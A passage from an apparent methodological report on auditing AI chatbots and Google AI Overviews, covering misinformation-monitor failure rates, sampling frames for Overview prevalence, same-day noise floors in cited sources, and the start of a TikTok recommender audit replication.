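| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 38% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 46% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 44% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 62% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 40% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 35% |

Two other editions don't belong in this series because NewsGuard changed what it tested. *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) covered seven languages. The 24% failure rate in *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) is for claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites.

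The share of answers that repeat a false claim has a standard deviation of 7.7 points across the nine months, about three times what we would expect from 300 independent answers a month. If the claims had changed but the chatbots had not, the chatbots' failure rate would have to vary from claim to claim with a standard deviation of about 24 points to explain this.

The table also shows that the headline result depends heavily on which months are compared. The share of falsehoods nearly doubled from one August to the next, but it fell from 30% to 20% from one July to the next. It had already reached 40% in December 2024, higher than in the later August.

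Averaging several months gives a better comparison because it includes more claims. The chatbots repeated false claims 26% of the time on average in the six months of 2024 and 28% in the three months of 2025, so the supposed doubling almost disappears. The average combined failure rate fell from 50% to 33%. With 60 claims in one period and 30 in the other, that fall is about three standard errors, assuming the same spread between claims, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Debunks seem to have replaced most of the non-responses, a much more favorable result than NewsGuard's headline suggests. The news in the summer of 2025 could still have been easier to check than the news in 2024. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a similar result, though, with chatbots repeating just over 28% of false claims.

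NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the higher number. It sells testing services and access to its catalog to AI companies, and it has since launched its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI. To promote the chatbot, NewsGuard mentions more than a year of monthly reviews and then says that leading models spread false claims "on average 35% of the time". The 35% is an average across chatbots in a single month. The average across the nine months in the table is 27%.

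The number of chatbots also changed, from 11 in July 2025 to ten in August, but this can't explain the rise in falsehoods from 20% to 35%. Even if the missing chatbot had made no errors in July, the other ten would have averaged only 22%.

Comparisons between chatbots in the same month are more reliable because all of them face the same claims. In August 2025, Inflection's Pi repeated 57% of the claims and Perplexity 47%, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. TechBriefly (2025) reports 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini. Perplexity had made no errors a year earlier, so its rate went from 18 points below the average to about 12 above it. Harder claims would have raised every chatbot's rate, so they don't easily explain why Perplexity lost its lead. But each chatbot's score comes from only 30 answers about ten claims, and a few claims that Perplexity happened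 to handle badly could account for part of the change.

### Why not keep the same claims?

Using the same ten claims every month would avoid differences in difficulty between one set of claims and the next, but the claims would become easier to check as they aged. Once journalists have investigated a claim, a chatbot with web search can find their articles and repeat the correction. If NewsGuard had kept its claims from July 2024, the chatbots would probably have improved on them even if they were no better at recognizing a new hoax. NewsGuard therefore tests claims in the month they spread, and warns that anyone who repeats an audit weeks later will probably get different answers.

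In the summer of 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) tested this more directly. It asked several models about a false claim or fake image shortly before publishing its own fact check, then asked the same question again afterwards. It listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Before publication, for example, ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real one from the Artemis II mission. Afterwards, only the two Gemini versions were still listed for errors about that picture. The six later errors included a new one, Grok's statement that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

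This design removes differences in difficulty because it compares each claim with itself. But it can't show that Full Fact's articles caused the improvement. Other outlets may have published corrections at the same time, and some errors may have disappeared by chance. In a later project, described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and found a handful of clear inconsistencies. To measure the effect of its fact checks, Full Fact could have asked about some claims twice before publishing anything. Full Fact also lists errors without saying how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. Google and OpenAI objected to the test, which used APIs and included some older models.

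Companies can also change how their systems respond to the particular questions that a tester publishes or shares with them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard that July. After NPR shared failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. If NPR repeated the test with the same queries, the results would partly reflect these changes.

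NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, asking a neutral and a leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. All six, along with Google's AI Overview, rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

Some of the apparent improvement from 65% in August 2025 may come from differences between the tests that favor the later result. NPR used no malign-actor prompts. It also left out Pi and Perplexity, and without those two, the August 2025 average would have been 69%. Some of the narratives dated from December, so fact-checkers had had seven months to respond to them. However, NPR's scoring was fairly strict. It did not count a Meta AI answer as a debunk when the answer attributed a fake story to the magazine Le Point and included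 doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

Google objected that the queries didn't represent normal use, as it had with Oumi's quiz. The objection is probably right here too, since an Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 queries, a far higher share than for trending searches.

NPR also scored ordinary search results for the same queries, and NewsGuard's monthly monitor could do the same. A first page of results failed if the only relevant ones repeated the falsehood uncritically. When only answers that didn't challenge the falsehood at all counted as failures, chatbots failed less often than search results, and AI summaries failed more often. If NewsGuard had scored search results in June and July 2025, it would have had a separate measure of how hard each month's claims were to check. The measure would be imperfect because search engines change too, but a month in which both chatbots and search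 results got worse would suggest harder claims.

Repeating a few claims would provide another check. In July 2025, NewsGuard could have asked again about three of June's claims, which would have meant 99 extra answers from its 11 chatbots. The claims should be chosen at random, because the hardest ones would probably look easier the second time by chance. If the chatbots had failed on the repeated claims as often as in June, the overall fall to 25% would probably have come from easier new claims. If they had failed less often, the reason could have been either better chatbots or newly published fact checks. More failures would suggest that the chatbots had got worse, since new fact checks should have made the old claims easier.

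## How often does Google show an AI answer? Three sampling frames compared

Google objected that the queries in both Oumi's quiz and NPR's test didn't reflect normal use. A researcher can answer that objection by using searches that people actually made. Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, did this with the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. Of the Google searches in those records, 18% produced an AI summary, Pew's name for an AI Overview (*Google users are less likely to click on links*, 2025).

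For the US later that year, Aral and colleagues reported that Google showed AI answers for 67% of queries taken from older datasets. In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues found AI answers for 13.7% of trending searches. Each of these studies used a different sampling frame, meaning the list or source from which researchers draw their queries.

### What 900 Americans searched for

Pew's 900 participants belong to a panel run by the polling company Ipsos, which recruits by drawing postal addresses at random. Some panelists also agree to install an app that records the pages they visit on a phone, tablet or computer. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* reports that 1,254 of these panelists answered a Pew survey in November 2023. By March 2025, 1,102 were still active, 992 of those agreed to share their individual records, and 900 of them used a tracked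 device that month.

The app's records gave Pew the search terms but not the contents of the results pages. Pew therefore had a scraping service rerun the searches between April 7 and 17. Of 68,879 unique searches, 12,593 brought up a summary.

Pew's 18% is therefore the share of searches from March that produced a summary in April. Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged* criticizes this delay because Google changes which queries get Overviews from month to month. The delay matters most for Pew's better-known finding, that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one, because some of those people will have seen a different page from the one Pew saved. It matters less for the overall rate, but the true rate for March was probably a little below 18%, since Overviews were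 spreading quickly that spring. In Semrush's keyword database, their share rose by more than 3 percentage points a month between January and March.

The sample leaves out people who refuse to be tracked and searches on devices without the app. Ipsos provides internet access to households that lack it, but doesn't invite them to join the tracked panel. Pew analyzed only Google searches because it couldn't reliably identify AI summaries on other search engines.

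Google told Search Engine Journal that Pew had used a "skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic". It had criticized The Markup's (2020) sample of searches, which was not random, on similar grounds. The gaps in Pew's panel could skew the results, but Google didn't mention them in its statement or give a rate of its own. Of the three frames, Pew's is the closest to everyday use.

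The precision of a random sample depends on its size, not on the fraction of the population it covers. Search Engine Journal also quotes Duane Forrester, formerly of Microsoft's search engine Bing, who considered the sample of 68,879 searches far too small next to almost 500 billion Google searches a month. But even if clustering by person made those searches only as informative as a fifth as many independent ones, the margin of error would be less than 1 percentage point. The article's much larger margins, 8 to 14 points depending on the age group, apply to shares of people.

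Participants made about 77 searches each on average. If everyone had made 77, each with an 18% chance of showing a summary, nearly all of them would have seen at least one, but only 58% did. A minority of heavy searchers probably made most of the searches, so the 18% mostly describes their results. To find the rate for a typical person, a researcher would calculate each participant's rate and then average those rates, using weights that make the panel resemble the population.

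### Why 67% and 13.7% are so far apart

The three studies differ much less if we look only at questions:

| | Pew | Aral and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Real searches by panelists | Older datasets | Trending searches |
| Dates of the results | April 2025 | August and September 2025 | March and April 2026 |
| Overall rate, US | 18% | 67% | 13.7% |
| Rate for questions | 60% | 74% (seven countries) | 64.7% |
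| Questions as a share of queries | At most 31% | 66% | 7.6% |

The overall rates are up to 53 points apart, but the rates for questions are within 14 points of each other. Pew didn't report how many of the searches were questions, but they can't have made up more than about 31%, because 60% of questions produced a summary and summaries appeared on 18% of all searches. The share of questions in the older datasets is therefore at least twice the share in these Americans' real searches.

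To see how much the mix of queries explains, we can combine the rates from one study with the mix from another. The trending rates were 64.7% for questions and 9.5% for other searches, so even if every trending search had been a question, the overall rate would have been slightly below the 67%. Applying the older datasets' rates to the trending mix is harder, because Aral and colleagues divide the other queries into statements (45%) and navigational queries (15%), while Xu and colleagues don't. The result must lie between the two extremes in this table:

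| Mix of queries | Activation rates | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trending | Trending | 13.7% |
| Older datasets | Trending | 46% |
| Trending, with all other queries navigational | Older datasets | 19% |
| Trending, with all other queries statements | Older datasets | 47% |
| Older datasets | Older datasets | 60% |

(The last row gives 60% and not 67% because Aral and colleagues report the rates for each style only for seven countries together, and the US rate is above their average.)

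The first and last rows differ by about 47 points. At the trending rates, the change in the share of questions accounts for 33 of those points. At the older datasets' rates, the mix of query types accounts for between 13 and 41, depending on how the trending searches that aren't questions are classified. Many of those searches are names of people and teams. GPT-4o-mini sorted the queries for Aral and colleagues, and if it would label most names as statements, the true figure is near the lower end of that range.

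Query form therefore explains much of the gap but not all of it, since even the lowest estimate, 19%, is above 13.7%. Some of the remaining gap may come from how questions were defined. Xu and colleagues counted a search as a question only if it began with one of 15 words, such as "how" or "is". GPT-4o-mini classified each query from its full text, so it could recognize questions that began with other words.

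Subject and length probably matter more. Half of the trending searches were about sport, and many concerned same-day events, for which Google may hold back Overviews. About 52% had only one or two words, and fewer than 5% of those produced an Overview, compared with 8% of such short searches in Pew's data. Google could also have changed its rules in the six months between the two studies, and the studies used different software to detect Overviews. The published figures are not enough to work out how much of the remaining difference is due to each cause.

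### Recording searches as people make them

A browser extension can record the results page when a user sees it, so researchers don't have to repeat the search later. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used one for an experiment with 1,065 Americans in January and February 2026. They randomly assigned participants to see Google as usual, have Overviews hidden, or use AI Mode for every search. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it clicked on 38% fewer outside websites than people whose extension hid it.

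The extension also recorded how often Google produced an Overview, including Overviews that the extension then hid. Google produced one for about 42% of the 70,132 searches by the 770 people in the first two groups. The rate was almost the same in both groups, so hiding Overviews doesn't seem to have changed what people searched for.

Agarwal and Sen recruited their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their main browser, on a desktop computer. They also had to have been online on at least ten of the previous 20 days, and to have visited Google at least ten times and at least 25 different websites in that period. These rules kept out people who used their computers mainly for surveys, but also excluded light users. Those who remained made about 6.5 searches a day, compared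 with 2.5 in Pew's panel.

The 42% is more than twice Pew's rate. Overviews could have become more common in the nine months between the two measurements, but the people and devices also differed. Pew's app covered phones, where people may search differently. The extension also recorded pages as participants saw them, including any effect of their accounts and search history.

Agarwal and Sen attribute the gap between their 42% and the 67% to the choice of queries. Xu and colleagues started their study of trending searches only a month after this experiment ended, and Google is unlikely to have cut the rate by two-thirds in that time. A larger share of questions can't explain the difference either. At the rates for trending searches, 59% of the participants' searches would have to be questions to reach 42%, nearly twice the upper limit for Pew's panel. More likely, ordinary searches for things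 like recipes or symptoms bring up Overviews much more often than athletes' names do, even when they aren't phrased as questions. Agarwal and Sen plan to add an analysis by type of query, which could test this.

### Five kinds of sampling frame

| Frame | Whose searches it covers | What it misses | How it changes | Can others draw from it again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public query datasets | People who used a particular service when it compiled the data | Newer topics and ways of searching | It doesn't, so it gets old | Yes, exactly |
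| Trending lists | People searching for whatever is suddenly popular | Rare searches and steady ones | Daily, with the news | Only if somebody saved the lists |
| Keyword databases | The general public, as far as the vendor can estimate | Rare, long and very new searches | Whenever the vendor updates it | Only with access to the same version |
| Volunteers' browsing logs | Members of the panel | People who refuse tracking, and untracked devices | As members leave or change their habits | Not the same searches, but they can recruit a new panel by the same rules |
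| Company logs | Everybody who uses the product | Searches on competing products | Constantly | Usually only the company can |

The sampling frames that are easiest to reuse tend to be the least like current searches. Anyone can download the public datasets and repeat Aral and colleagues' approach, but people typed most of those queries years ago. Browsing logs are much closer to real use, but they contain private searches, so researchers often can't share them.

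Volunteers also differ from other users in ways that weighting may not correct. Pew can give more weight to young men if the panel has too few of them, but it can't know whether those who accept a tracking app search for the same things as those who refuse.

Google's logs would show how often Overviews appear, and at least one regulator has this information for its own country. Google gave the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, monthly data on searches and on the Overviews it displayed. The CMA's *Market Outcomes* compares the display rate in December 2024 with the rate in June 2025, but the published version omits both numbers and the word that would show whether the rate rose or fell.

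The other figures in the document still give a lower limit for the British rate. In June 2025, ChatGPT received between 10% and 20% as many queries in Britain as Google Search did. The CMA says Google showed Overviews for more queries than ChatGPT received. If that was true in June, the rate was above 10%. This is consistent with Pew's 18% but doesn't rule out a much higher rate.

In the same data, mobile devices account for 70% to 80% of Google searches in Britain, so a desktop study misses most of them. If the American share is similar, Agarwal and Sen's 42% applies to less than a third of searches, and the overall rate depends mostly on the mobile rate.

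Publishers will get some information from Google's logs. The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to tell them how often its AI features displayed their content and how often people clicked on it. But these figures combine AI Overviews with AI Mode and cover only each publisher's own pages, so they can't show what share of all searches brings up an Overview.

### Weighting by search volume

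A keyword database usually estimates how many people search for each phrase. Researchers can use these volumes to estimate the share of searches that bring up an Overview, which can be very different from the share of phrases that do. This example uses invented numbers:

| Group of queries | Share of different queries | Share of all searches | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1% | 50% | 5% |
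| Fairly common | 19% | 30% | 15% |
| Rare | 80% | 20% | 40% |

Counting each distinct query once gives an overall rate of 0.01 × 5 + 0.19 × 15 + 0.80 × 40, or about 35%. Weighting queries by how often people search them gives 0.50 × 5 + 0.30 × 15 + 0.20 × 40, or 15%. Semrush's figures are shares of keywords, so they are the first kind of average. Estimating how much AI text people see requires the second kind.

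Researchers can use two simple methods to estimate the share of searches that show an AI answer. The first is to draw queries with probability proportional to their volume and take a plain average of the results. The second is to draw queries with equal probability and weight each result by the query's volume. The second method is risky because a few queries with very high volume can determine the whole estimate.

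Stratified sampling avoids this. The researcher divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number of queries from each. If W_h is group h's share of all searches, p_h its activation rate and n_h the number of queries drawn from it, the overall rate is again the weighted average Σ W_h · p_h, and its standard error is

SE = √( Σ W_h² · p_h · (1 − p_h) / n_h )

This assumes that volume makes no further difference within a group. Suppose the researcher can run 1,500 queries. A plain random draw from the list would include only about 15 very common queries, although these account for half of all searches, and the standard error would be about 2.9 points. Drawing 500 queries from each group would reduce it to 0.8 points. The most efficient division makes n_h proportional to W_h · √(p_h · (1 − p_h)), which in this example gives close to equal sample sizes.

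Strata can also combine volume with question form, topic or device, which guarantees enough queries in small but important groups, such as health. The weights then keep these groups from distorting the overall rate.

Rare queries are the hardest to weight. A database may have no usable search volume for a long question that three people asked last month, even though such questions may add up to a large share of searches. Browsing logs can help show roughly what share of searches falls outside the database. Across several waves, the choice between old and updated weights again depends on the estimand.

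### Keeping the frame's rules

The CMA's comparison shares a problem with Google's trending list, whose rules can change between waves. For 2024, Google counted the searches with an Overview by scaling up a 10% sample, but for 2025 it used a different dataset that covers all searches. With billions of searches a month, a random 10% sample would give almost exactly the right rate. But the two datasets may define a search differently, or treat repeated and automated searches differently. The CMA notes that Google measures search volume in several ways. The dataset changed between December 2024 and June 2025, the two months that the CMA compares.

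Researchers who build their own frames should therefore save the queries they sent and, if the license allows it, the full list they sampled from, with its date and the volumes on that date. They should also save their rules for removing duplicates, excluding languages or adult content, and deciding which people qualify. If a later team repeated the extension experiment without requiring at least ten Google visits, it would recruit lighter users, and the rate could change for that reason alone.

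Saved rules show that a frame has changed, but not how much the change affected the result. To measure the effect, researchers need to use both versions of the frame for at least one period. If Google had also calculated the December 2024 rate from the new dataset, the CMA could have subtracted the effect of the switch.

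## Separating real change from chance: repeated requests on the same day

Even if the frame, the query and the product stay the same, two requests can get different answers. Language models generate text partly at random, and the searches behind an answer can return different pages each time. A difference between Monday's answer and Friday's can therefore reflect chance, real change or both. For example, Xu and colleagues found low overlap between the sources of Overviews on different dates, but this could be partly due to chance.

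To separate real change from chance, a researcher can send the same query several times within a wave. Each request is a draw, and the agreement between two draws from the same wave is the noise floor. If answers a week apart agree as much as answers a minute apart, there is no sign of real change.

In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) measured the noise floor of Google's AI Overviews. AEO and GEO are marketing terms for getting AI answers to mention a client. The researchers founded a company that sells such measurements. In July 2026, they ran 100 searches on commercial subjects, without brand names, three times a day on six days, for a total of 1,800 requests.

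Their measure is retention, the share of the pages cited in one answer that another answer also cites. Retention averaged 66% between two answers on the same day and 48% between the first day and the last, eight days apart. Since about a third of the sources were missing from another answer on the same day, the 52% missing after eight days can't all be counted as sources that Google replaced over that time.

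### Missing from one answer or gone for good

Mehri and colleagues describe the problem with two quantities, M_t and π. M_t is 1 if a source belongs to the set that Google's system uses for a query on day t, and 0 if it doesn't. Each draw shows a source in the set with probability π, independently of the other draws, and never shows a source outside it. The set is a statistical device, and Google need not keep such a list. Ecologists use the same model for wildlife surveys, because an observer can miss an animal that lives in the forest.

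If π is 0.66, a source that never leaves the set will still be missing from about a third of the answers. Even three draws without a source are weak evidence that it has left the set, because a source with a π of 0.63 has a (1 − 0.63)³, or 5%, chance of being absent from all three while still in the set.

In another panel of Overviews from the same month, 46% of the websites in one wave were missing from the next. Mehri and colleagues estimate from their model that only about 4.5% had really left the set, so chance could account for most of the apparent turnover. That estimate relies on a separate panel with same-day repeats, and the company has not finished reviewing it.

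### Why one draw per wave is not enough

Mehri and colleagues prove that, with one request a day, no number of days of data is enough to distinguish chance from change if some of the change is fast. They illustrate the proof with two simulated systems.

Both systems have a set of sources that changes slowly. In system A, nothing else changes, and each draw shows a source from the set with probability 0.60. System B also leaves out a newly chosen random 20% of the set each day, and each draw shows a remaining source with probability 0.75. Overnight differences in system A's results therefore come almost entirely from chance, while those in system B's also reflect a real change in which sources are available.

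A researcher who sends one request a day will see a given source from the slow set with probability 0.60 in system A and 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 in system B. In both systems, as long as the source stays in the slow set, whether it appears one day doesn't affect whether it appears the next. Any given sequence of appearances and absences therefore has the same probability in A as in B, so the researcher can't distinguish the two systems, however many days the study runs.

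A second draw on the same day can. If the first draw shows a source, the source must be in that day's set, so the second draw will show it with probability π:

P(both draws show it) / P(first draw shows it) = P(M_t = 1) · π² / (P(M_t = 1) · π) = π

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sources left out at random each day | None | 20% |
| Agreement one day apart | 0.561 | 0.562 |
| Agreement eight days apart | 0.379 | 0.375 |
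| Agreement on the same day | 0.600 | 0.750 |

The calculation assumes that the draws are independent. If a company stores an answer and sends it again, the same-day agreement will be too high. This seems to be rare in chatbots. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times each from two countries, usually within minutes. Fewer than one in a thousand pairs of answers to the same prompt had identical text. They didn't test AI Overviews, so a study of those would need to check for identical answers first.

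### Why more queries cannot replace more waves

Some events affect many queries on the same day, such as an update to the product, a technical fault or a big news story. Suppose that the true retention between two days is f, that such events shift the result by u_1 on the first day and u_2 on the second, and that each query adds its own random error ε. The average over n queries is then

R = f + u_1 + u_2 + (average of ε)

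and its variance is

Var(R) = 2σ_u² + σ_ε² / n

where σ_u and σ_ε are the standard deviations of the daily shifts and the query errors. More queries shrink only the last term. The daily shifts stay in the average even with a million queries.

Researchers often calculate a margin of error by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new list of queries at random from the old one, recalculating the result, and repeating this many times. But if they resample only the queries, every repetition uses the same days, so the margin of error leaves out daily shifts.

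Mehri and colleagues simulated this with daily shifts of 4 percentage points and query errors of 25 points. The first and last columns below are from their simulation of retention one day apart. The two in the middle follow from the same assumptions:

| Queries | Margin of error from resampling queries | Actual standard error | Intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±5.7 points | 4.7 points | 76% |
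| 1,600 | ±0.7 points | 3.8 points | 16% |

These are supposed to be 95% intervals. Using 64 times as many queries makes the margin eight times narrower but hardly reduces the actual error. NewsGuard's monitor has the same weakness because it uses too few claims, rather than too few days.

Daily shifts also occur in practice, although their size is harder to determine. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent the same 200 queries about bird feeders to Gemini on nine consecutive days. National Geographic's website received about 3% of the citations on the first day and almost none on the other eight. Sending more queries on the first day might only have made the misleading 3% figure look more certain.

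Scores may also vary with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. The average score didn't drift, but about 20% of its variation followed daily and weekly rhythms, which together moved it by up to 14 points out of 100. The researchers suspect that this happens because providers save computing power when their servers are busy. They tested only one problem, so it is unclear whether other questions would become harder at the same times. If each question had its own rhythm, the effects would partly cancel out in an average across questions.

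### An unusual first day

The July panel had a problem of this kind. On its first day, the sources agreed less with those of every other day, however far apart the two days were. Mehri and colleagues collected data on days 0, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, which gives these pairs:

| Days apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of days | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
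| Pairs that include the first day | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only pairs seven and eight days apart both include the first day, so an unusual first day looks just like a gradual loss of sources. Across all 15 pairs, retention fell by 1.04 points for each additional day between them. Adjusting for the first day reduced this decline to 0.35 points a day. For whole websites instead of individual pages, the same adjustment reduced the decline from 0.64 points a day to 0.02.

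The original margin of error for the 48% was about 4 points either way, but it came only from resampling queries. Mehri and colleagues now suggest a range of roughly 44% to 56%.

The 66% and the 48% may not be comparable. The 66% compares single answers, but the paper doesn't specify whether the 48% does too or combines each day's three answers. Other counts in the paper suggest that it combines them, because they imply about 13 cited pages per query per day, while a single Overview typically cited eight or nine in other studies.

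Combining answers can lower the agreement even if nothing changes. Suppose every Overview cites six pages that always appear and three that never appear again. Two single answers share six of their nine pages, or 67%. Three answers combined contain 15 different pages, so two combined lists share only six of 15, or 40%. If real Overviews resemble this example, chance could account for the whole fall from 66% to 48%. (If all sources had the same π, combining answers would raise the agreement instead.) Comparing single answers at every distance would show whether the fall reflects real change.

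Before analyzing the data, the researchers had also committed to projecting retention to 28 days. The projection was 31%, and the company changed a product specification that had assumed individual pages would last. The researchers no longer treat the projection as a finding. In their simulations, the same method applied to six days of data typically gave about half the true 28-day value, because it assumes that retention keeps falling toward zero. If some sources stay indefinitely, retention levels off instead. A model that allows for leveling off was right on average but far too imprecise, with results from 0.28 to 1.94 times the true value.

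Dividing by the noise floor doesn't change the projected rate of decline. If R is the retention and N the noise floor, then log(R/N) = log R − log N, so the division moves the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. They had expected the division to at least make the projected decline cautious.

In the panel, 15% of the pages that Google cited on only one of the first three days appeared again on the last day. The share was 52% for pages cited on two of those days and 82% for pages cited on all three. Overviews on these searches therefore seem to have a fairly stable core of sources and many others that come and go.

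### How much changes overnight, and how much over weeks?

*Don't Measure Once* has a longer daily series and a separate set of repeated requests. The researchers, one of whom is affiliated with the company that supplied the daily data, sent 32 questions in German to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode. After almost eight weeks of daily requests, they sent each question up to ten more times in quick succession. This table compares the overlap of the cited sources, measured as Jaccard similarity:

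| Topic | Consecutive days | Within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Selling property | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Sporting goods | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Telecommunications | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Answers from consecutive days agreed in their sources about as much as answers to repeated requests on the same day, so there is no sign that the sources changed overnight by more than chance. If only one of two answers cites any sources, the pair counts as zero agreement in the daily column, whereas the repeated-request column excludes answers without sources. This difference lowers the daily figures, so it can't explain why they are as high as the repeated-request figures.

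In a separate ChatGPT panel, Mehri and colleagues found nearly the same thing. The similarity between cited websites was 0.30 for immediate repeats and 0.28 for different days.

Most of the turnover in sources from one day to the next is chance, but small real changes could still add up, and over a few months much of the turnover is real. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) followed 651 questions about home internet in the US for 90 days. Two ChatGPT answers from the same day had a similarity of only 0.15 in the pages they cited, so chance had a very large effect here too. But with hundreds of questions over two weeks, the researchers could tell which pages ChatGPT cited often and which it cited rarely. They then compared pages from the same website to see whether these differences lasted. Within a two-week window, 63% to 67% of the variation was repeatable. Ten weeks later,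 the share of variation still in common was 14% for ChatGPT and 29% for Gemini.

The noise floor also differs a lot between products. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same time, on the same type of device and from the same place. The sources from the two runs had a Jaccard similarity of 0.78 for ordinary Google results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

The 0.66 for Overviews is a Jaccard similarity, while the 66% in the July panel is the share of pages retained. If two equally long lists share a proportion r of their pages, their Jaccard similarity is r / (2 − r), so a retention of 66% corresponds to a similarity of about 0.50. The Overviews in Grossman and colleagues' study were therefore more stable, perhaps because the queries covered many subjects besides shopping.

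Researchers can also use a noise floor to judge differences unrelated to time. The sources of Overviews and ordinary results had a similarity of only 0.18, far below the floor of either, so chance can't explain the difference. Grossman and colleagues also checked whether SerpApi, which ran their searches, returned what a person would see. Overviews one researcher collected by hand matched SerpApi's as closely as two SerpApi runs matched each other.

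### Choosing draws, waves and span

Every wave needs at least two draws of the same query, but for an average over many queries, two or three are usually enough. If queries truly differ with a standard deviation of σ_q, and draws of the same query with σ_d, the variance of an average over n queries with k draws each is

(σ_q² + σ_d² / k) / n

For a fixed total of N = n · k requests, this equals (k · σ_q² + σ_d²) / N, which grows with k. Once there are enough draws to measure the noise floor, additional requests should therefore go to new queries. One draw per query can be enough to study a large change in an average. Aral and colleagues sent each query once per country and year, and chance differences largely cancel out over more than 11,000 queries.

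Judging a single query takes many more draws. *Don't Measure Once* recommends at least seven to estimate how often an answer mentions a brand, because it found that the standard error then falls to 8 percentage points. The real error is higher, as the researchers acknowledge, because they took those seven draws from the same ten answers that they used as the true value. Drawing all ten would have shown no error. A single draw had an error of 37 points, so seven independent draws would have an error of 37 / √7, or about 14 points. Getting below 10 points would take 14 draws.

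The number of requests needed also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues looked at which item a chatbot names first when someone asks for a list, such as the best board games. If one item came first much more often than any other, eight requests almost always identified it. If the top two were within 10 percentage points of each other, eight requests picked the right one only 51% of the time, and 25 requests only 60%. In such cases, reporting how often each item comes first is better than naming a winner. Sielinski (2026), in *From Stochastic to Stable*, proposes collecting responses until the ranking of websites settles and the differences between them exceed the measured uncertainty, rather than fixing the number of requests in advance.

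The number of waves determines how well daily shifts average out. For a comparison of a days before an update with b days after it, the standard error from these shifts is

σ_u · √(1/a + 1/b)

With shifts of 4 points, the error is 5.7 points with one day on each side and 2.5 points with five. Results from neighboring days may be correlated, in which case each day adds less information. If the correlation between one wave and the next is ρ, then n waves are worth about n · (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ) independent ones, so thirty daily waves with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about ten.

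The margin of error should then reflect both queries and waves:

1. Draw as many queries as the panel contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same with the waves.
3. Recalculate the result, leaving out any comparison of a wave with itself.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

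With only six waves, even this range is rough. If only one pair of waves is a given distance apart, no calculation can show how much another pair that far apart would have differed.

The span should be longer than the period of interest, so that several pairs of waves cover that period. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many sources last for four weeks. Eight weekly waves, from day 0 to day 49, contain four pairs that are 28 days apart: days 0 and 28, 7 and 35, 14 and 42, and 21 and 49. No wave belongs to more than one pair, so one odd day can distort only one of the four. Shifts of 4 points cause an error of 2.8 points in the average of the four pairs, compared with 5.7 points for a single pair. If all the waves run on the same weekday and at the same hour, daily and weekly rhythms should affect them equally. With 100 queries and two draws of each per wave, this design takes 1,600 requests,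 200 fewer than the July panel.

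## Repeating an audit years later, and what a crawl must record

A team that sends queries every week can repair its crawler whenever something breaks, but after a gap of several years, somebody usually has to rebuild it. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) did this in January and February 2025 for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. They repeated experiments on the short-video platform's recommender, the algorithm that chooses videos for each user's "For You" feed. Boeker and Urman (2022) had run most of these experiments in summer 2021 for *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*.

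TikTok's feed has no queries to repeat, so the researchers repeated the behavior of test accounts. A program operated these accounts in pairs through TikTok's website. Both accounts in a pair watched the feed at the same time, but one did something extra, such as liking videos about pets, while the other served as the control. If their feeds differ more than those of two accounts that behave identically, the extra action is probably the reason.

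In each session, an account went through 250 videos and spent at most two minutes on each. It returned for three more sessions about a day apart, which gave the recommender time to respond. Mosnar and colleagues tested the effects of location, longer watching, liking and following in 17 scenarios, most of them with a single pair of accounts.

### What had broken since 2021

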